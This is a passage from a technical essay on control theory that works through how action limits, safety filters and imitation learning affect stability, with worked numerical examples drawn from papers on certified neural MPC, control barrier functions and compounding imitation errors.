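With L_G = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.3. The policy a = 0.5s reaches it under a constant error, but for a = −0.5s the largest possible effect is 0.04.

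### Stability lost to an action limit

Without control, the state of the system s' = 1.2s + a grows by a fifth at every step. The policy a = −0.7s gives s' = 0.5s, which halves the state each time. Suppose the rules limit the action to |a| ≤ 1, and the correction step projects each proposed action onto that range.

From s = 4, the policy proposes −2.8, the system executes −1, and the next state is 3.8. Seven such steps bring the state down to about 1.4, where the proposal is within the limit and the state again halves at each step. From s = 6, the system also executes −1, but the next state is 6.2, then 6.44, and after 20 steps it is 43. The boundary is s = 5, where the strongest permitted action exactly cancels the system's own growth of 1 per step.

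Projection onto a fixed interval is nonexpansive, and L_G is 0.7 with or without the limit, so the factor L_s + L_a · L_G is 1.9 in both cases. Both numbers stay the same even though the system recovers from every state without the limit and only from states between −5 and 5 with it. A better policy wouldn't help outside that range, because the system already executes the strongest action the rules allow. The designer has to check whether the permitted actions are strong enough in every state the system may reach.

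### The CAIS stability claim

Miller's drift theorem concerns a single decision, but he also argues that governance doesn't introduce unbounded divergence in trajectories as long as the decision drift is bounded and the dynamics are stable under bounded input perturbations.

We can test this argument on the example above. Suppose the actuator can deliver actions between −5 and 5, the policy proposes −0.7s within that range, and the rules still permit only |a| ≤ 1. Starting from s = 6, the system recovers without governance but diverges with it. The drift theorem still holds at every step, because the drift never exceeds 4, the projection is nonexpansive and L_π is 0.7.

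Miller's conclusion doesn't apply here because the example violates his condition on the dynamics. He doesn't specify whether "dynamics" means the system alone or the system with the uncorrected policy. The system alone fails the condition because even a small constant push makes the state grow without limit. The system with the policy also fails it because disturbances of up to 4 can drive it away from s = 6. An actuator without limits would let the uncorrected policy withstand any bounded disturbance, but then the proposals, and with them the drift, could grow without bound.

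When the dynamics alone meet the condition, little of the rest of the theory is needed. In s' = 0.8s + 0.3a, if two trajectories start from the same state and their actions never differ by more than D, their states stay within 1.5D of each other. This bound holds for both a gate and a projection, and for a policy with any Lipschitz constant, or even none.

Miller omits the condition for federated training. He infers that the difference in state between training rounds is bounded from Lipschitz dynamics and bounded drift alone. But dynamics such as 1.2s + a are also Lipschitz, so the bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though the difference stays finite over any fixed number of them.

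### Lyapunov functions, disturbances and contraction

A Lyapunov function V, the kind of certificate that Wei and colleagues computed, must decrease at every step until the system reaches its target. For s' = 0.8s + 0.3a with a = −s, the function V = s² falls to a quarter of its value at each step. This calculation uses the actual next state, so its result depends on the direction of the feedback.

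We can use the same function, V = s², to find the boundary in the system with the action limit. Between −5 and 5, V falls at every step until the state reaches zero, and beyond that range it rises. A system that starts with V below 25 therefore stays within that range and converges to zero. In practice, finding a suitable V and checking it in every state is difficult.

Disturbances complicate the picture, because a ship in a steady crosswind may never settle exactly on its course. Control engineers then ask for input-to-state stability, which means that the influence of the starting state fades and the remaining error stays below a limit that depends on the size of the disturbance. For s' = 0.5s + w, where w is a disturbance of at most W,

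|s_t| ≤ 0.5ᵗ · |s₀| + 2W.

With an action limit, this may hold only for some starting states and small disturbances. If a disturbance pushes the limited system by up to 0.2 at each step, the boundary moves from 5 to 4. Countering a push of 1 takes the whole permitted action, so no starting state is safe.

Contraction compares any two trajectories with each other, instead of comparing one trajectory with a target. A strong version appears in the work of Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that two trajectories, with states s and z and actions a and b, always satisfy

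‖s_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ · ‖s₁ − z₁‖ + C · Σₖ ρ^{t−k} · ‖aₖ − bₖ‖,

where the sum runs over the steps from 1 to t. For a system with a policy in the loop, a and b stand for disturbances added to the policy's actions. The constant C lets a difference grow temporarily before it shrinks, so the choice of norm matters less than in the simple recursion.

A system can converge to its target without contracting at every step. In the limited system, two copies at 3 and 4 both execute −1, and their difference grows from 1 to 1.2. The difference keeps growing until at least one copy is close enough to zero that its proposed action is within the limit. This takes longer the nearer the starting states are to 5, so no single C works for all starting states between −5 and 5.

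### From checked points to a whole region

At every time step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to find the sequence of actions that minimizes a cost function and respects the constraints, then executes only the first action. Engineers know how to prove that such a controller is safe and stable, but the repeated planning takes time. A network that imitates the controller is faster. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) gives conditions under which such a network inherits these guarantees without any correction step.

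They first choose a limit ε on how far the network's action may differ from the planner's. An error of that size moves the next state by at most L_a · ε, so they treat it as a disturbance and design the planner to withstand it. The planner keeps its predicted states away from the constraints by a margin that, n steps ahead, equals

L_a · ε · (L_sⁿ − 1)/(L_s − 1).

Each plan must also end in a region where a simple backup controller decreases a Lyapunov function. Together with further conditions, this ensures that the planner always finds another feasible plan and that the closed loop is input-to-state stable.

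The remaining task is to prove that the network stays within ε of the planner everywhere, although a computer can compare them only at finitely many states. This is where the Lipschitz bounds come in. Let κ be the planner's decision and π the network's. If a state s lies within δ of a checked state c, then

‖κ(s) − π(s)‖ ≤ ‖κ(s) − κ(c)‖ + ‖κ(c) − π(c)‖ + ‖π(c) − π(s)‖ ≤ (L_κ + L_π) · δ + e,

where e is the largest error at any checked state. The total is at most ε if every state has a checked neighbour within

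δ = (ε − e)/(L_κ + L_π).

Alsmeier and colleagues applied this to a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations. They set ε to 0.05, a tenth of the action's range, and allowed an error of 0.01 at the checked states. They estimated L_κ at 3.15 and used weight projection to keep L_π below 3.5. This gave a δ of about 0.006, and covering the region at that spacing took 6.4 million states.

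The trained network met both requirements, with an error of at most 0.0014 at the checked states and a certified L_π of 3.4999. In 100 simulated runs from new starting points, it never broke a constraint, and its largest error was 0.00086. It took 0.59 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 20.73 for the planner.

The network's Lipschitz bound is a proven upper bound, but L_κ is only an empirical estimate, which Alsmeier and colleagues obtained by measuring the planner's slope at 10,000 points. They also estimated the constants of the reactor's dynamics numerically. The theorem is rigorous when its constants are true upper bounds, so for this reactor the certificate is only as reliable as those estimates.

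The planner's decision may also jump where a different set of constraints becomes active. The inequality then requires the checked neighbour to lie in the same smooth region as the state, which a fine grid doesn't guarantee. The stability theorem assumes that every well-behaved state has such a neighbour. It handles the irregular states by adding random noise with a continuous distribution. If those states have zero volume, the system lands on one with probability zero, which is why the theorem guarantees stability "almost surely".

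The number of checked states grows quickly with the number of state components. Halving δ for the reactor would take about 16 times as many states, or roughly 100 million, and with ten components it would take about 1,000 times as many. The safety margin can also become large. In a second test, the planner controlled the altitude of a simulated drone, planning 30 steps ahead with L_s = 1.05. By the end of the plan, the margin took up 31% of the permitted range of altitudes and 37% of the range of speeds. Like the simple recursion, the formula for the margin does not account for later actions partly correcting an earlier error.

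### Safe but stuck

A safety filter can keep a system within its limits and still prevent it from reaching its target. Suppose the action sets the velocity of a vehicle moving in a plane. The target is the origin, and the policy a = −s steers straight towards it. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0), and the vehicle touches its far side at (4, 0). The policy outputs (−4, 0), which points directly into the obstacle. The closest permitted action is (0, 0), so the vehicle stays where it is.

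With this policy, a vehicle escapes the trap if it touches the obstacle even slightly to one side of (4, 0). The filter removes only the inward part of the proposal, so the vehicle slides around the obstacle. But an autopilot may correct sideways errors more strongly than it moves forward, to stay on a planned track. If a policy proposes −x in the forward direction and −5y sideways, any vehicle that touches the obstacle within about 41 degrees of the stopping point slides back to it, which makes the trap a stable equilibrium.

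Near that point, the governed decision changes smoothly with the state, so measuring its sensitivity wouldn't reveal the problem. The problem would be visible in the audit log, which shows the same drift of 4 at every step while the vehicle doesn't move.

*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) gives the general rule that a filter creates a stopping point on the edge of the safe region wherever its corrections can exactly cancel the motion that the proposal would cause. The paper also shows that such a point must be stable, attracting all nearby trajectories, if as many constraint boundaries meet there as the state has components and the boundaries aren't tangent to one another. In a plane, two overlapping exclusion zones are enough, so if the filter stops a vehicle in the corner between them, small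 disturbances won't free it.

Some controllers combine the filter with a Lyapunov function V in a single quadratic program. The program strictly enforces safety but only penalizes shortfalls in the required decrease in V. Tan and Dimarogonas show in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that this can also create stopping points well inside the safe region, away from any obstacle.

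For example, take a system whose state changes at the rate s + a, with V = s²/2 and a required decrease of at least 2V per unit of time. If the program minimises the squared action plus the squared shortfall, it chooses

a = −2s³/(1 + s²).

At s = 1, the action is −1 and the state stops changing. Close to the target of 0, the action is too weak to stop the state from growing, so the system moves away and settles at 1 or −1. Weighting the squared shortfall 100 times as heavily moves these resting points to 0.1 and −0.1 but doesn't remove them.

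Tan and Dimarogonas modify the program so that it creates no unwanted stopping points inside the safe region and makes the target locally stable. The change also removes one type of stopping point on the region's edge, but another type can remain. Reis and colleagues describe other remedies from the literature, such as rotating the Lyapunov function so that the system approaches the obstacle from a different angle. All of these methods require knowing the dynamics.

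### Learning a stable policy from an expert

A policy that imitates an expert makes small errors, and these can accumulate because each error leads to a state the expert might not have visited. Two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether a Lipschitz policy avoids this accumulation.

*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) gives the optimistic result. It considers a ball of radius r around the target and an expert whose every action reduces the distance to the target to at most ρ times its previous value, where ρ < 1. The learned policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_π and differs from the expert by at most ε anywhere in the ball. If the observations are off by up to ζ, the executed action differs from the expert's by at most E = L_π · ζ + ε.

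From any state in the ball, the expert's action would lead to a state within ρr of the target. The learner's error moves that state by at most L_a · E. If

L_a · E ≤ (1 − ρ) · r,

the next state is still in the ball, where the error bound holds again, so the argument can be repeated for every later step. The distance to the target then satisfies

‖s_t‖ ≤ ρᵗ · ‖s₀‖ + L_a · E/(1 − ρ).

If ρ = 0.5, L_a = 1, L_π = 2, ζ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, then E = 0.5 and the system ends up within 1 of the target. The expert in this proof minimises a long-term cost, which acts as the Lyapunov function.

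The bound ε must hold in the whole ball, but the demonstrations contain only finitely many states. Al Makdah and colleagues extend the bound to the remaining states in the same way as the certified planner. If every state in the ball lies within δ of a demonstrated one, the error is at most the training error plus δ times the sum of the two policies' Lipschitz constants. They assume the demonstrations start from random states throughout the ball and calculate how likely a given number of demonstrations is to cover it.

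A tighter Lipschitz limit makes the policy less sensitive to ζ but may raise ε. In one simulation, the expert's policy for steering a vehicle had a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. With a limit of 1, the learner reproduced the expert exactly. With a limit of 0.1, it followed the intended path less accurately, but observation errors of up to 0.5 barely affected it.

### How imitation errors compound

Simchowitz and colleagues also study smooth experts and smooth learned policies, but they measure imitation error only along the expert's own trajectories. The learner isn't given the dynamics and can't experiment. The system is contracting in the strong sense defined earlier, both on its own and when the expert controls it.

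Even so, they construct problems in which the error in operation can be 1.05ᴴ times the imitation error after H steps, a factor of about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The growth stops only at a ceiling proportional to 1/(M · L_π²), where M limits the policy's curvature and L_π is its Lipschitz constant. Lowering L_π raises this ceiling, so stricter smoothing doesn't prevent this growth. The result applies to every learning method that returns a smooth policy, either without random noise or with noise that doesn't depend on the state.

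The proof centers on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues leave one parameter open, and for one choice of it the systems are as follows, where x and y are the state components and a and b are the actions.

| | Next x | Next y | Expert's a | Expert's b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.4x + 0.6y + a | −0.6x + 0.2y + b | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.6x |
| System 2 | −0.9x + 0.6y + a | 0.2y + b | 0.9x − 0.6y | 0 |

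Both systems are stable without any control, and in both the expert brings x to zero in one step. If every demonstration starts with x = 0, the expert chooses a = −0.6y and b = 0 in both systems. The learner can copy this perfectly, but the demonstrations don't include how the expert reacts when x is not zero.

Suppose the learned policy is a = kx − 0.6y. In system 1, each step multiplies x by 1.4 + k, so x shrinks only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4. In system 2, the multiplier is k − 0.9, so k must be between −0.1 and 1.9. No k satisfies both conditions, and even the best compromise, k = −0.25, makes any error in x grow by 15% per step in both systems, or by a factor of 16 in 20 steps. The learner needs to know the direction of the feedback, which it can't determine from these demonstrations or a Lipschitz constant.

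Doing nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would imitate the expert poorly. The expert's −0.6y term cancels the influence of y on x, which in system 1 keeps x from growing. A learner that copies this term but not the expert's response to x removes that stabilizing influence without replacing it.

To complete the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region where the learner must imitate a complicated function and inevitably makes a small error in x. When they trained networks on this problem, the error in operation rose during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Purely random actions eventually did better than every learned policy because the system damps their effects. Policies that planned several actions and executed them without observing the state in between also avoided the exponential growth.

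Two further theorems show the limits of the result. If the system may be unstable without the expert and has enough state components, the error can double at every step up to a ceiling, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. If the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations spread smoothly over a region with no missing directions, simple imitation works. The error when the learned policy runs is at most the imitation error times a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps, plus a small term for thinly covered states.

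### Why the two results don't conflict

Al Makdah and colleagues assume that the error is small everywhere in the ball, which is not true in the two-system example. There the expert multiplies the distance to the target by at most 0.2, and L_a is 1, so the stability condition allows an error of at most 0.8r. But the experts' responses to x are −1.4 and 0.9, and any k differs from one of them by at least 1.15. In at least one of the two systems, the error near the edge of the ball therefore reaches 1.15r or more, even though the imitation is perfect wherever x is zero.

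Their assumption about the data would also rule the example out. Demonstrations that start throughout the ball would include states with x ≠ 0, and these would reveal which of the two systems the learner is controlling. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem on well-spread data also supports the conclusion that demonstrations must cover the directions in which errors can push the system. This can require many demonstrations. Placing a demonstrated state within r/10 of every point in the ball takes at least 10,000 states when the state has four components and 10 billion when it has ten.

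Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a positive result that uses the policy's Lipschitz constant directly. If the learned policy makes the closed loop contracting with constants C and ρ, the error in operation is at most

C · (2 + L_π)/(1 − ρ)

times the imitation error, for any number of steps. With C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and L_π = 2, the factor is 8. The constant L_π affects the size of the factor, but the bound exists only because the closed loop is contracting.

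The learner in the negative result can't check for contraction because it doesn't know the dynamics. If it did, it could discard every policy that fails to stabilise the system. A designer who builds a safety filter usually has a model of the dynamics, because the filter needs one to predict which actions are safe. The designer can use the same model to test the learned policy together with its correction step. In the two-system example, the model would show whether k should be negative or positive.
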